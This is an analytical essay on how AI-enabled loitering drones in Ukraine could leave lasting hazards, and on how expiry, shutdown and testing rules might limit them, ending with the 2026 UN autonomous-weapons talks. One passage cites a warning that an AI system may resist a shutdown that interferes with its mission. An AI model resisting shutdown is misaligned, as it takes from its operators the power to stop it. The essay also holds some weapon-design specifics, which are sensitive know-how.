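Unexploded drones, most of them aimed by people, are already a clearance problem in Ukraine. Paul Heslop, the UN's senior mine action adviser there, recalled one that hit a block of flats at night and failed to explode. Emergency teams moved the residents out, made the drone safe and let everyone return within two hours, according to UN News' *Civilian dangers multiply as drones transform Ukraine's battlefield* (2026). This quick response depended on a trained team being close by and on people seeing the drone arrive, and no one is likely to see a drone that loses its signal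 and comes down in a forest.

UNMAS describes drones that have fallen or become entangled with their payloads intact as a new category of unstable, movement-sensitive explosives in civilian areas. Bomb disposal teams have had to develop new procedures for removing them. Odessa Journal reports that people in the Zaporizhzhia region frequently find unexploded Shaheds after heavy attacks, and that emergency workers have found small "butterfly" antipersonnel mines that Russian forces used as extra warheads on Molniya drones. Ukrainian police say a fallen drone may also contain sensors that set it off when someone tampers with it.

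AI-guided drones also sometimes fail to detonate. Some of the Molniyas that failed in Zaporizhzhia stayed largely intact. Better software would not make these remnants safe, because the danger comes from the warhead and the fuze. It might even leave more of them, if a drone that finds no match for its target flies on until it falls.

Some evidence suggests that a waiting drone with a flat battery is less dangerous than a dud submunition. Videos of Ukrainian ambush drones show two stages of arming on the pilot's screen, first "ARMED" and then "BOMB ARMED" once the chase has begun, as Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* reported. If such a drone never took off again, its warhead would probably be unarmed. Most submunitions, by contrast, arm as they fall. But soldiers and small workshops build many of these drones, and their fuzes vary. Unarmed munitions can also be dangerous. In the Norwegian tests,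 almost a fifth of unarmed M85 bomblets exploded after rough handling.

The drones also leave fibre-optic cable behind. Counter-IED Report's *Glass cobwebs in the fields* says there are millions of kilometres of it in Ukrainian fields and calls it a new challenge for demining teams. The cable doesn't explode, but deminers have to work through it.

### Finding a weapon that has moved

Floods in Bosnia usually moved mines only a few metres, but a basic Molniya drone has a declared range of up to 40 km. If one is lost within 100 metres of a 40 km route, it could be anywhere in an area of 8 km² (40 km × 0.2 km). Searching that much ground for one warhead would be too expensive. If the drone chose its own path or chased a target, the area would be larger.

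A crashed drone is easier to see than a mine, since it is bigger and lies on the surface. There may also be evidence in it of who sent it. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could access the terrain images it used to navigate and the code that showed which targets it was trained to recognise. Bondar identified 705 components relevant to AI in Russian drones and traced more than half of them to companies with headquarters in the United States.

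Traceability does little for a tractor driver in Kharkiv. Someone has to find the drone before its computer can show its route, and knowing who made the chip doesn't make anyone responsible for clearing the field. Traceability could be more useful to a government claiming compensation or proving a violation than to a clearance team.

### Whether anyone could switch it off

Lewis expected remote deactivation to make the danger after a war almost non-existent. This is plausible for some waiting drones for a while, because a drone can receive a shutdown command as long as its receiver is on. TAF's drones could receive one for two weeks. After that the battery is flat, and a radio command can't disable the explosive that remains.

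The weapons that most need remote shutdown are the least likely to have it, because armies remove radio links that the enemy jams. The share of cable-guided drones among those Ukraine's National Guard uses rose from about 20% to 70% (Vivdych, *20% to 70%*, 2026). A cable can carry a shutdown command, but only while it is unbroken and someone is at the other end. The AI version of Russia's Molniya drone has no control antenna, so there is no link to jam or to use for recall (Euromaidan Press, *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected*, 2026). Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute lists the ability to work without a constant link among the main attractions of autonomous weapons (*A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*).

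Drones with no communication link have so far done little harm after the fighting, because they have the shortest lives. If engineers built such a weapon to wait for long periods, remote shutdown would offer no protection.

### Would the software still recognise a civilian?

A camera with good software might distinguish a soldier from a child, which a pressure plate cannot do. This is probably the best argument that AI-enabled weapons would do less harm than mines in the same place. Malcius expects future waiting drones to distinguish military equipment from civilian objects.

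The AI-guided attacks in Ukraine give this argument little support. The Russian software was trained to find propane tanks and petrol stations, and it was pursuing the target its users had set when three civilians died. Recognition can spare civilians only if the people who train the weapon want it to.

Vehicles are a problem even for an army that wants to spare civilians, because soldiers and civilians may use the same ones. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 29, 2025* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, cites Russian military sources who claimed that Russia bought over 40,000 Chinese motorcycles in 2024 and planned to buy up to 200,000 more in 2025, along with 60,000 other light vehicles. Donbas said that his battalion's mines most often destroyed motorcycles and all-terrain vehicles. A weapon for this front therefore has to treat a motorcycle as a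 target. After the war, a farmer may ride the same model, perhaps army surplus, down the same road. A weapon that identified the motorcycle perfectly would still attack the farmer, because its camera could not detect that the war had ended.

Recognition also gets worse as the world changes from how it looked in the training images. Trees grow back, people rebuild houses and repaint trucks, and a model trained on wartime pictures has to classify scenes unlike those it was trained on. Bondar provides indirect evidence that armies know this. The Russian company Kronshtadt offers a system called Mushtra-E that repeatedly retrains drones' recognition software on new images from the user's own aircraft, which would be unnecessary if one round of training lasted.

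Civilian research gives an idea of the size of the effect. *WILDS* (2021), a set of tests by Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, includes the task of classifying buildings and land use in satellite images. Models trained on images from before 2013 were tested on images from 2016 onwards. In the region where the models did worst, accuracy was about a third, compared with about half when the training and test images came from the same period. Part of that gap comes from differences between regions, and classifying buildings in satellite images is a different task from recognising a truck from the ground, so the numbers don't transfer to weapons. They do show that a few years can matter a great deal. Comparable measurements for weapons would settle much of this question, but armies have little reason to publish them.

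As its recognition gets worse, an ageing weapon may attack less often because it misses targets, or it may attack the wrong people because it mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles. Which error is more common depends partly on the software's confidence threshold for attacking. An army in the middle of a battle has reasons to set that threshold low, which makes mistaken attacks more likely.

Today's drones run out of power long before their surroundings change much, so for them degradation is mainly a problem during the war. It would become a problem after the war for a weapon that can wait for years with solar power or a sensor that wakes it, because no one would retrain it once it was forgotten.

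### What large numbers would do

TAF builds more than 80,000 drones a month, or about 960,000 a year. Most are not waiting drones. But suppose all of them were, and each waited the full 14 days. Counted in the same way as live mine-years:

- Drones: 960,000 × 14 ÷ 365 ≈ 36,800 live years.
- Pressure mines that would equal this over 30 years: 36,800 ÷ 30 ≈ 1,230.

The drones a very large manufacturer makes in a year would threaten passers-by for about as long, in total, as 1,230 pressure mines left in the ground for thirty years. This comparison slightly understates the danger from drones, since each one can threaten more ground than a mine's pressure plate. Even so, short battery life greatly reduces how long weapons that work as designed stay dangerous.

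Weapons that fail are much more worrying. If 10% of those drones came down without exploding, roughly the failure rate of the M85 in Lebanon, they would leave 96,000 warheads, not far below the 115,453 antipersonnel mines that teams destroyed worldwide in 2025. The 10% is only an illustration, since nobody has published a failure rate for these drones in the field. But even 1% would leave 9,600 warheads, and other companies and countries build drones too.

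Cost limits the number of AI-enabled weapons less than it used to. The Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone costs a few hundred dollars, much more than a $50 mine but very little for an army. RSI Europe says that drones that wait for targets cost more than standard ones, so units keep them for valuable targets. That may hold for a while, though Ukrainian drones became cheap very quickly once factories made them in volume.

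### When the maker is gone

Weapons that run on software depend on companies that can fail. Bondar reports that by August 2025 industry observers described Kronshtadt as heading for bankruptcy, with heavy debts and lawsuits from its subcontractors. If it closes, drones that rely on the Mushtra-E system could lose their updates. This risk is limited because the system lets an air force retrain the models itself, and a weapon left in a field would not receive updates even if the company survived.

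A maker's disappearance matters more to the people who have to take the weapon apart. Armies designed the M14 and the PMN in large programmes, and deminers can look up how their fuzes work. Volunteers and civilian engineers first built and modified the Molniya in garages, in close contact with soldiers at the front, before the Russian state paid for mass production. Dozens of variants may exist without drawings, and by the time a farmer finds one, its builders may be impossible to trace.

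## How could an AI-enabled weapon be made to stop on time?

An AI-enabled weapon can stop because a timer expires, its battery runs out, someone orders it to stop, or nobody renews its permission to continue. Armies and navies have fitted timers and batteries to mines for more than fifty years, so there is a record of how well they work, but there is almost no such record for stop commands or renewable permissions. Today's drones run out of power within days or weeks anyway, so these methods matter most for a weapon that could wait for months, pick its own targets and lose contact with the people who left it.

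### A timer that needs no signal

A fixed timer starts at launch or arming and, after a set time, either detonates the weapon or locks its fuze. It needs no radio link or surviving army, and it has the best record of any option. Every American mine off North Vietnam had shut off by the time the clearance ended, and even under pessimistic assumptions, expiry removes about 95% of the danger of a scattered minefield.

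Timers fail more often in the field than on test ranges, partly because American scatterable mines never start their clocks if they miss the arming signal. A drone could avoid this if its clock started when the crew switched it on, so it would still expire if it crashed on the way to its target.

A timer cannot respond to events. If a crew launches a drone with a 30-day timer the day before a ceasefire, the drone stays dangerous for the first 29 days of the ceasefire. A shorter timer reduces this problem, but the army then has to replace its weapons more often.

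Designers also have to choose what a weapon does when its time runs out. Self-destruction leaves little to clear, but nobody checks whether people are nearby before it explodes. Ukrainian drones have reportedly waited on the roof of a damaged school. In places like that, it would be safer to lock the fuze and leave the warhead for a bomb disposal team.

### A battery that nobody can recharge

A sealed battery works as a crude timer, and engineers can make it more exact by deliberately draining it. The American M86, a small mine that special forces lay by hand, has to work for about four hours. *Pursuit Deterrent Munition Reserve-Cell Ammonia Battery Redesign Analysis* (Printz, 1991) describes its "killing load", a resistor that drains the battery so that nothing is left after the self-destruct deadline. The resistor was originally 2,000 ohms and the rest of the electronics about 50,000, so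 roughly 96% of the current went through the resistor.

A waiting drone could also be built to drain its own battery. With a simple vibration sensor, 100 watt-hours might last about 14 months. A resistor drawing 0.14 watts (100 watt-hours ÷ 720 hours) would empty the same battery within 30 days, however efficient the sensor.

Relying on the battery to run out fails if the drone has a solar panel or if someone fits a fresh battery. A battery that seems flat in frost can also recover in warmer weather. And an empty battery disables only the parts that need it. Soldiers often fit FPV drones with rocket-propelled grenade warheads, many of which have a fuze with a crystal that generates current when crushed. Unless the crew or the workshop has replaced that fuze, a plough could still set off the warhead years after the drone's battery died.

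### Clocks that are wrong, and an expiry date in code

A clock that only counts elapsed time is hard to falsify. An ordinary quartz crystal drifts by perhaps 20 parts per million, or about ten minutes a year. A weapon that expires on a calendar date is more vulnerable because it has to get the date from a source that could be falsified.

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, had a built-in expiry date of 24 June 2012, stored as eight bytes in its settings, according to Securelist's *The Day The Stuxnet Died*. The first known variant began to spread in June 2009, so its makers had allowed it three years. Each time the worm ran, it checked the date on the infected machine, and after the deadline it stopped copying itself to USB sticks, according to Defense One's *Stuxnet's kill switch seen as unusual feature* (2012).

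Two features of this design would be dangerous in an explosive weapon. Stuxnet took the date from the infected computer, so a machine whose clock was several years slow would have kept spreading the worm after the deadline. The deadline also stopped only the copying, and the rest of the code could still run, much as a mine with a dead battery still contains its explosive. The attackers may not have set the date for safety. Costin Raiu of the security company Kaspersky, quoted by SecurityWeek, thought they had probably planned to retire or replace the worm by then.

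Weapons often take the date from satellite navigation signals, which an enemy can jam or falsify. The date can also be wrong without enemy interference. The original GPS signal numbers the weeks from 0 to 1,023 and then starts again, about every 20 years, and some older receivers have then shown a date two decades in the past. A weapon that relied on such a receiver would expire about 20 years late.

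The safest design uses an onboard timer to measure elapsed time and lets outside signals shorten the weapon's life but never extend it. The weapon also shuts down if the time reading is missing or impossible, including after a power cut. The military drawback is that a loose connector could shut down a working weapon during a battle.

### Limits on area and on the number of attacks

An area limit prevents a weapon from attacking outside a boundary its users have set, but it does not limit how long people inside are in danger. The manufacturer whose drones killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut described how they worked: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) explains that the statement applied within a selected area. The minefield boundaries in the Falklands protected people because they were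 fences with signs, but a farmer cannot see a boundary that exists only in a drone's memory.

A limit on area also depends on the weapon's position fix. The Ukrainian naval drone that exploded in Constanța had drifted there after jamming. A drone can stop if it loses its fix, but if an enemy feeds it a false one, it may attack in the wrong place while its software registers no fault. A drone that also compares the ground below with stored images, as the Russian Molniya can, could shut down whenever the images don't match its reported position. A limited fuel supply restricts the area less precisely, but nobody can falsify it.

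A limit on the number of attacks needs only a counter or a small supply of ammunition, and is useful for sentry guns and for drones that return to reload. But a mine can attack only once, as can a drone that destroys itself, so the limit doesn't make either safer. A field of 10,000 mines is already limited to 10,000 attacks, and each mine can still harm the first person who walks into it.

### A stop command or a permission that lapses

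A stop command is a message that tells an active weapon to shut down. A lapsing authorisation lets a weapon attack only while it holds a valid permission, which expires unless a new coded message renews it. Both can use the same radio and the same kind of code, but if contact fails, a weapon that depends on a stop command can remain active, while one with a lapsing authorisation must stop attacking once its permission expires.

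| Event | Weapon with a stop command | Weapon with a lapsing authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy jams the radio | Stays active | Stops when the current permission ends |
| A strike destroys the headquarters | Stays active unless another post can send the command | Stops unless another post can renew the permission |
| The army dissolves | Stays active until its battery dies | Stops when the current permission ends |
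| The weapon's receiver breaks | Stays active | Stops when the current permission ends |
| An enemy steals the codes | The enemy can switch it off | The enemy can keep it active |

Malware has used both built-in expiry and remote shutdown. Duqu, which is related to Stuxnet, had a lifespan of 30 days, while Flame's controllers issued a kill command after researchers had discovered it, according to SecurityWeek. Such a command can reach only machines that are still in contact.

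A rough calculation shows how much the difference could matter. Suppose an army leaves behind 1,000 weapons that pick their own targets, and each can wait 10,000 hours, or 1.14 years. Counted in the same way as live mine-years:

- The army dissolves and nobody sends the stop command: 1,000 × 1.14 = 1,140 live years.
- Someone sends it at once and it reaches 95% of them: 50 × 1.14 = 57.
- Each permission lapses after three days: 1,000 × 3 ÷ 365 ≈ 8.
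- The same, but the lapse fails in 1% of weapons: about 8 + 10 × 1.14 ≈ 20.

The 1% is a guess, because no field record exists for such a device. If the true figure were 5%, the total would still be only about 65 live years, close to the total for a stop command that nearly always arrived.

Requiring regular renewals to keep a weapon active offers no protection if the renewals are automatic. A transmitter in a bunker or a satellite could go on sending them for years after its operators had left, keeping the weapons active. A person should therefore have to approve each renewal. In Bosnia, accreditations for clearance teams lapsed because the Demining Commission had no members to renew them. That was bad for clearance, but a weapon's authorization should lapse in the same way when its army has dissolved.

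A stop command is still worth adding because it can end the danger on the day of a ceasefire instead of three days later. It works best when the weapon's permission to operate would also expire on its own.

### Switches in exported weapons

In the summer of 2014, ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with American equipment that had belonged to three Iraqi divisions, including tanks and helicopters. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain then argued, in Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, that the United States should consider building remote shutdown into the weapons it supplies. In his simplest version, a tank or missile would stop working after a set date unless it received a coded signal from a satellite. In a summary on Slashdot, Zittrain compared this with land mines that expire and suggested renewing a tank's code about every six months.

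The proposal leaves open who should hold the codes. If buyers held them, Iraq could have disabled the tanks it lost, but the codes may disappear when a government falls. If suppliers held them, the codes would survive the buyer's collapse, but many buyers would buy from someone else. Zittrain also considered the UN Security Council, where a veto would usually block a shutdown. For weapons left after a war, the supplier looks like the best holder because it usually still exists after the army it armed has collapsed. It would also find it harder to deny responsibility for weapons it was still renewing.

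Zittrain also warned in Scientific American that such switches might encourage governments to export more weapons, and that everyone would be worse off if thieves then learned to bypass the switches. The same worry applies to expiring mines.

There is little good evidence that exporters already build remote shutdown into weapons, and the two accounts here are second-hand. Modern Diplomacy's *The Programmable Diplomatic Kill Switch* (2017) repeats a claim that French manufacturers have put processors with remote shutdown into exported military equipment. Zittrain mentions a report that Margaret Thatcher obtained codes from France to disable Argentina's Exocet missiles during the Falklands war.

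Cost is a weaker objection than it was. Modern Diplomacy argues that it matters less as the weapons become more expensive, from shoulder-launched missiles to strategic drones. Small drones are cheap, but most already contain a processor and a radio, so the check would mainly be extra software. Reception is a bigger difficulty. When Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?* asked how a switch could work without phone towers, Zittrain pointed to the links that already control drones from thousands of miles away, but a drone hidden under trees or snow may not receive those signals. The Molniya with no control antenna could not receive a renewal, so a timer is its only realistic option.

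### Could an enemy exploit the shutdown?

Soldiers have good reasons to distrust a weapon that someone else can turn off. The National Research Council's *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001) warned that a minefield under an operator's control becomes useless if the enemy kills the operator or disrupts the link. One commenter on Schneier on Security's *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014) thought that a new way in for hackers was a greater risk than captured equipment, and another noted that a GPS jammer cost as little as a couple of hundred dollars.

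Stopping on time is harder for AI-enabled weapons, because armies want autonomy partly so that weapons can keep fighting without a communications link. *Stop Saying "AI" (2026)* describes systems whose autonomous functions take over if communications fail. A weapon that stopped as soon as it lost contact would not serve that purpose.

This objection largely doesn't apply to timers and draining batteries, because they have no receiver to jam or hack. An enemy might still wait for a minefield to expire and then attack. American scatterable mines make this harder by exploding at varying moments in the last fifth of their set time, though an attacker who knows the set time can still wait until it has passed.

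The best reply to concerns about jamming is that a weapon with lapsing authorisations does not need a constant link. If each authorisation lasts 72 hours, a drone can find and attack a target in that time without any contact. An enemy would have to block every renewal for three days to disable it, and a jammer that transmits for that long is easier to locate and destroy. But the weapon can also stay dangerous for up to 72 hours after its army has gone. Commanders will want a longer period than is safe for civilians, so a rule would have to set the limit.

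Cryptography can, in principle, answer most of the objection that an enemy could hack the weapon. An enemy without the key cannot forge a digitally signed message, and the Scientific American proposal cites the codes that already lock American nuclear weapons. Keys can still leak. If the design uses only authorisations that expire, an enemy with a stolen key can keep a weapon running, which gives little advantage in battle but could endanger civilians later.

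Armies also benefit when their weapons expire, since their own troops have to cross the same ground. The National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations* called the American stock of self-destructing, self-deactivating mines "militarily advantageous".

The objection is strongest for a weapon that soldiers' lives depend on from minute to minute, such as a sentry gun at a base, but these weapons usually have a crew nearby who can restart them or at least fight on without them. For weapons that nobody is watching, I think the objection justifies a permission that lasts for days, but not one that never expires. An American project of about 2000 to replace long-lived antipersonnel mines used a similar compromise. According to the National Research Council, if a commander facing an overwhelming attack turned on an override like Spider's, the munitions would destroy themselves after four hours.

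### A backup that shares no parts

The M86 mine had several ways to shut down on time. A timer was meant to explode it, a low-voltage circuit would explode it if the battery grew weak, and the killing load would drain whatever energy remained. All of them relied on the same battery. In severe cold the battery sometimes started badly, and some mines then exploded within minutes of arming and others after the deadline.

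A drone's systems share even more parts. One battery often powers the motors, radio, computer and fuze, and a single crash can damage them all. A backup should therefore sit in the warhead, with its own small battery and clock, so that it still works if the warhead breaks away from the airframe. One option is a fuze that needs power to stay armed. When the small battery dies, a spring returns the fuze to its safe position. The spring could rust or freeze, like the switches on anchored naval mines, so the main device should not also depend on a spring.

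Software is another part that the shutdown mechanism may share with the rest of the weapon. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems (2025)* also warns that an AI system may resist a shutdown that interferes with its mission. This is speculative for current drones, whose software recognises a vehicle and steers towards it, but a simple precaution is to have the shutdown circuit cut power to the fuze directly, without passing through the targeting computer.

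### Remains that people can find and handle

Most of the cost of clearance is searching, so making a dead weapon easy to find saves more money than making it slightly more reliable.

The simplest measure is to build in enough metal to trigger a detector, as the 1996 protocol requires for antipersonnel mines. Angola has had trouble with mines that contain very little metal. Even governments that want to keep mines can accept a detectability requirement. The American policy of 2004 set a deadline of February 2005 for removing all undetectable mines from the arsenal, according to the Heritage Foundation.

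Metal parts help detectors find a weapon, but less so on a battlefield full of shell splinters. A passive radio tag, like those in shop labels, needs no battery and could be told apart from splinters, though its range is short and the enemy could search for it too. Small drones already track their position for much of a flight, and a log of where each one landed would shrink the search area if the army kept it and handed it over to clearance teams.

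A clear written warning in the local language, with a symbol, is better than a bright colour alone, because people can misread a colour. In Afghanistan in 2001, American aircraft dropped both yellow bomblets and yellow food packets, and American broadcasts had to warn people about the difference.

Technicians also have to be able to make the weapon safe, and the M85's self-destruct device made that harder. Designers could add a visible sign of whether the fuze is armed and a way to lock it from outside. Manufacturers could deposit drawings with the UN or another body likely to outlive them. Deminers would still treat each weapon as live, but they would know more about its design and condition.

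### How many tests are enough?

If a shutdown device passes all 29 of its tests, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence only that it fails less than 10% of the time. A device that failed 10% of the time would have about a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of passing all 29, which is just below the 5% cutoff for that level of confidence.

The general formula is (1 − f)ⁿ = 1 − c, where f is the highest failure rate that the tests leave plausible, n the number of tests without a failure, and c the confidence. Benedict (1968), in *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items*, uses it for devices that can work only once. At 95% confidence it gives:

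| Claimed failure rate | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 2,995 |

The last number also appears as a worked example in *Sample size required for no failures*, part of the manual for the statistics program reliability. If one test fails, the claim is no longer supported, and the manufacturer needs about 4,740 tests in all to support 1 in 1,000.

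For rocket parts, Benedict found that even 70% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 required about 1,200 tests, which was often too expensive. Small drones are much cheaper. At $500 each, 2,995 cost about $1.5 million, and TAF builds that many in little more than a day. The manufacturer can reuse the drones if the device locks the fuze without exploding, but testing a 30-day timer still takes 30 days.

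Using two independent shutdown devices reduces the number of tests needed. To reach a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a manufacturer could show that the main device fails less than 10% of the time and the backup less than 1%. This takes 29 + 299 = 328 tests and gives about 90% confidence that both claims hold. But the calculation assumes that no single fault disables both devices, which testing each device alone cannot show. Ruling out a shared fault in one weapon per 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests of the complete weapon, unless engineers can show from the design that the devices have nothing in common.

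The M86 mine shows that real tests can be far too small to verify a requirement. The army allowed one mine in 1,000 to explode after the deadline, but the acceptance test of July 1989 included only 12 self-destruct trials. Twelve successes would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 22%.

### Rough delivery, cold and long storage

By the formula, the almost 67,000 American tests that left no live mine support a failure rate below about 1 in 22,000, but a far higher share of Gators was left over in Kuwait. More tests under the same conditions would not have closed that gap, because the calculation covers only weapons like those tested and treated in the same way.

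Soldiers place the M86 by hand, but its battery came from the ADAM, a mine that artillery scatters. The spin of the artillery shell helped spread ammonia through the battery and start it. Without that spin, the ammonia spread poorly in the cold. In tests, only the batteries lying on their side failed. Printz concluded that features that help a munition in flight may harm it when someone lays it by hand. Ukrainian and Russian workshops now adapt munitions for drones in a similar way, usually with far less testing.

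The army had seen the fault before full production began. During trials in Alaska in the winter of 1986–87, some M86 mines exploded after their deadline. The evaluators recorded these as "no tests" because the weather was colder than the requirement specified. The fault appeared again in 1989, when engineers were testing a fix for a different problem, mines that exploded too early after heating.

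*MIL-P-48189D(AR)*, the army's specification for the ADAM, is stricter about temperature. It requires testers to keep loaded shells at up to 145°F (63°C) or down to −25°F (−32°C) for at least 24 hours before firing them. But it counts lost mines as "NO TEST". In one trial, testers had to recover only 200 of 288 mines, so up to 31% could be missing. Mines that get buried in mud or land far from the rest may well be the most likely to fail. A test of how many weapons a war will leave behind should count every missing one as a failure until someone finds it.

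Space engineers test their explosive devices more harshly. They take a random sample from each batch, heat it, cycle its temperature, and shake and shock it beyond what a launch should cause before firing it. Womack calculates in *Computing Risk of Pyrotechnic Devices Using Lot Acceptance Testing* that with a sample of ten devices and the usual margin of 6 decibels, about twice the expected vibration amplitude, a batch with one failure in 1,000 flights would have less than a one in ten chance of passing. With a 3-decibel margin, even a batch with seven failures in 1,000 could have a one in ten chance of passing.

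Harsh tests can therefore replace some of the thousands of ordinary ones. This substitution depends on assumptions about how strength varies between devices. It also works only for faults that rough treatment brings out, so shaking a drone will not reveal an error in how its software reads the date.

Storage matters because some weapons sit in a depot for years before use. After engineers added ammonia to the M86's battery to fix a cold-weather problem, some batteries started by themselves in the heat. *M86 Pursuit Deterrent Munition Battery Preactivation Analysis* (Printz, 1992) describes tests of 31 mines at rising temperatures. No battery started at up to 170°F (77°C), but five did at 180°F (82°C), and all five mines became duds. They were not dangerous because their safety pins were still in place, and the army told soldiers to inspect each mine before use. Testers should include weapons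 from the depot as well as the factory, and should drop, freeze and soak them before checking whether they expire.

### Why a software update reopens the question

Repeating a test on thousands of copies shows whether the hardware varies, but every copy of a program contains the same errors. If the shutdown code mishandles 29 February, 3,000 drones can pass a test in June and still fail together in a leap year. Testers therefore have to vary the conditions, including false dates, power cuts and lost signals, and repeat the tests when the code changes.

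The army already applies this principle to hardware. When a manufacturer wanted approval for a different timing chip in the ADAM, *MIL-P-48189D(AR)* required the army to fire 144 mines with the new chip alongside 144 with the approved one. A software update can change a weapon more than a new chip does, and a manufacturer can send it to thousands of drones overnight.

An update can also delay expiry without changing the timer. If engineers change only how a drone recognises trucks, and the new version cuts the power it uses while searching from 10 watts to 5, a battery that ran flat after 10 hours could last for 20.

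Putting the shutdown function on a separate chip that updates cannot alter would avoid much of the retesting after each update. The manufacturer would need to check only the conditions around the chip that the update could change, such as power use and the signals the chip receives. Without a separate chip, a system like Russia's Mushtra-E, which repeatedly retrains drones on new images, would need its shutdown tested again after every round of training.

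## What do the rules for autonomous weapons say about expiry, and what do they lack?

No treaty requires armies to fit any of these shutdown devices to autonomous weapons. The closest is one item in a list of measures that the GGE, the CCW's expert group, worked on from 2024 to 2026. In November 2026 governments agreed to start developing international rules, but they have not decided whether the rules will be binding.

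### The December 2025 draft

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over autonomous weapons and lists measures that states "should" take to provide it. States should limit the scale of an operation, including its duration, its area and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake on its own. They should also ensure that the weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization.

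The draft sets no maximum duration, so a commander who sets a ten-year limit complies with the measure. The term "timely" is equally vague.

The words "and/or" are a bigger weakness because they let an army satisfy the measure with a stop command alone, which is useless once nobody is left to send it. In the earlier example of 1,000 forgotten weapons, a stop command that never came left more than a hundred times as much danger as a permission that lapsed after three days, yet both designs comply.

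The measure is stricter for weapons without a radio link, though it is hard to tell whether the drafters intended this. After launch, nobody can deactivate a Russian Molniya drone that has no control antenna, so it would need a built-in mechanism to comply.

The draft uses the same names for the three mechanisms as Amended Protocol II, but leaves out the protocol's definitions and its requirement that one mechanism back up another.

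A firmer rule elsewhere in the draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", as international humanitarian law requires. A lawyer could argue that this covers any weapon that waits indefinitely, because nobody can limit its effects. But the general ban on indiscriminate attacks already applies to long-lived mines, and armies bound by it still lay them.

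### What the September 2026 report kept

By July 2026 the draft had lost a measure that restricted autonomous weapons to military targets. It still had four measures on human control, and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch urged delegates on 1 September to keep them all. Docherty's summary, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), includes limits on "time, space, and number of engagements" and the "ability to deactivate or neutralize" the weapon. If the summary is close to the draft's wording, the emphasis had moved towards deactivation by a person.

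Two days later the chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed a paragraph that closely resembled mine law. In the December version, states could not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. They could keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures, but had to destroy these once they no longer needed them. The Mine Ban Treaty has a similar exception for training.

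According to the automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. It was a loss, because states have kept their promise to destroy stockpiled mines better than their other promises about mines.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Paragraph 25 covers any combination of weapons and other components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and killing someone without a human operator intervening, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

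The shutdown measure probably survived, but this is an inference. The chair told a preparatory meeting the following week that the report specifies how people exercise control and lists "relevant measures", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. On the final evening, Türkiye referred to the rule on mission parameters as paragraph 36(d). That rule had been third of the four in Docherty's list, and the chair had since split one item in two. The numbering fits a list in which the shutdown measure had moved down to 36(e), but it would also fit one from which delegates had dropped the measure.

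There are reasons to be cautious about the report's strength. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report does not fully reflect the group's progress.

### Türkiye's recorded understanding

Türkiye joined the consensus subject to conditions, which it asked the chair to put on record. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations and that the word "must" in the text only restates duties that states already have. The delegate added that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law) and should not be read as requiring "constant direct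 human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also repeated its position that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument.

Existing humanitarian law contains no general rule that a weapon must expire, so on Türkiye's reading a shutdown measure in the report is advice. The report's status supports much of this reading, since the group's mandate was to formulate elements "without prejudging" the nature of a future instrument. France reminded delegates in the final week that they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

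Türkiye added that the rule on mission parameters does not prohibit autonomous functions that a person has authorised in advance, including navigation and self-protection. That is reasonable for a drone steering round a building, but it might also cover a drone that moves into the sun to recharge and so waits longer than its users planned.

### What exactly would have to shut down?

Aurel Sari, the lawyer who wrote the EJIL: Talk! analysis, thinks the new characterization may reach further than states intended. Earlier drafts required the parts of a weapon system to be "functionally integrated", but the adopted text requires only that they operate together. In a modern network, one drone may find the target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and another drone may strike. These roles can change from one attack to the next, so it is not always possible to tell in advance which combination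 forms the weapon system.

This raises a practical problem for expiry that Sari does not discuss. If an army can deactivate the "system" by turning off the computer that confirms targets, it may satisfy the measure while hundreds of armed drones still lie in the fields. Amended Protocol II avoids this problem because its self-destruct rule applies to each mine, and a rule for autonomous weapons would likewise have to apply to each warhead.

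The characterization excludes weapons whose users have picked the specific target. On 31 August and 1 September the group also considered excluding these weapons only if the users had determined the moment of engagement. According to the United Nations transcript, China objected that weapons that "can be activated passively", whose operators cannot know the moment in advance, have existed since the First World War, and that the change would bring many non-autonomous weapons under the text. Israel also objected because it thought what mattered was that a person had chosen the target. Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead, and the United States preferred "timing of attack".

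When the chair explained the exclusion on the final evening, he spoke of who chooses the targets and did not mention timing. Norway had earlier given the example of an enemy vehicle with a known number plate. If an army orders a drone to wait beside a road for that vehicle, and the exclusion has no time condition, the drone falls outside the text however long it waits. It could still be waiting after the war has ended and the enemy has sold the vehicle to a farmer.

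### The mandate of November 2026

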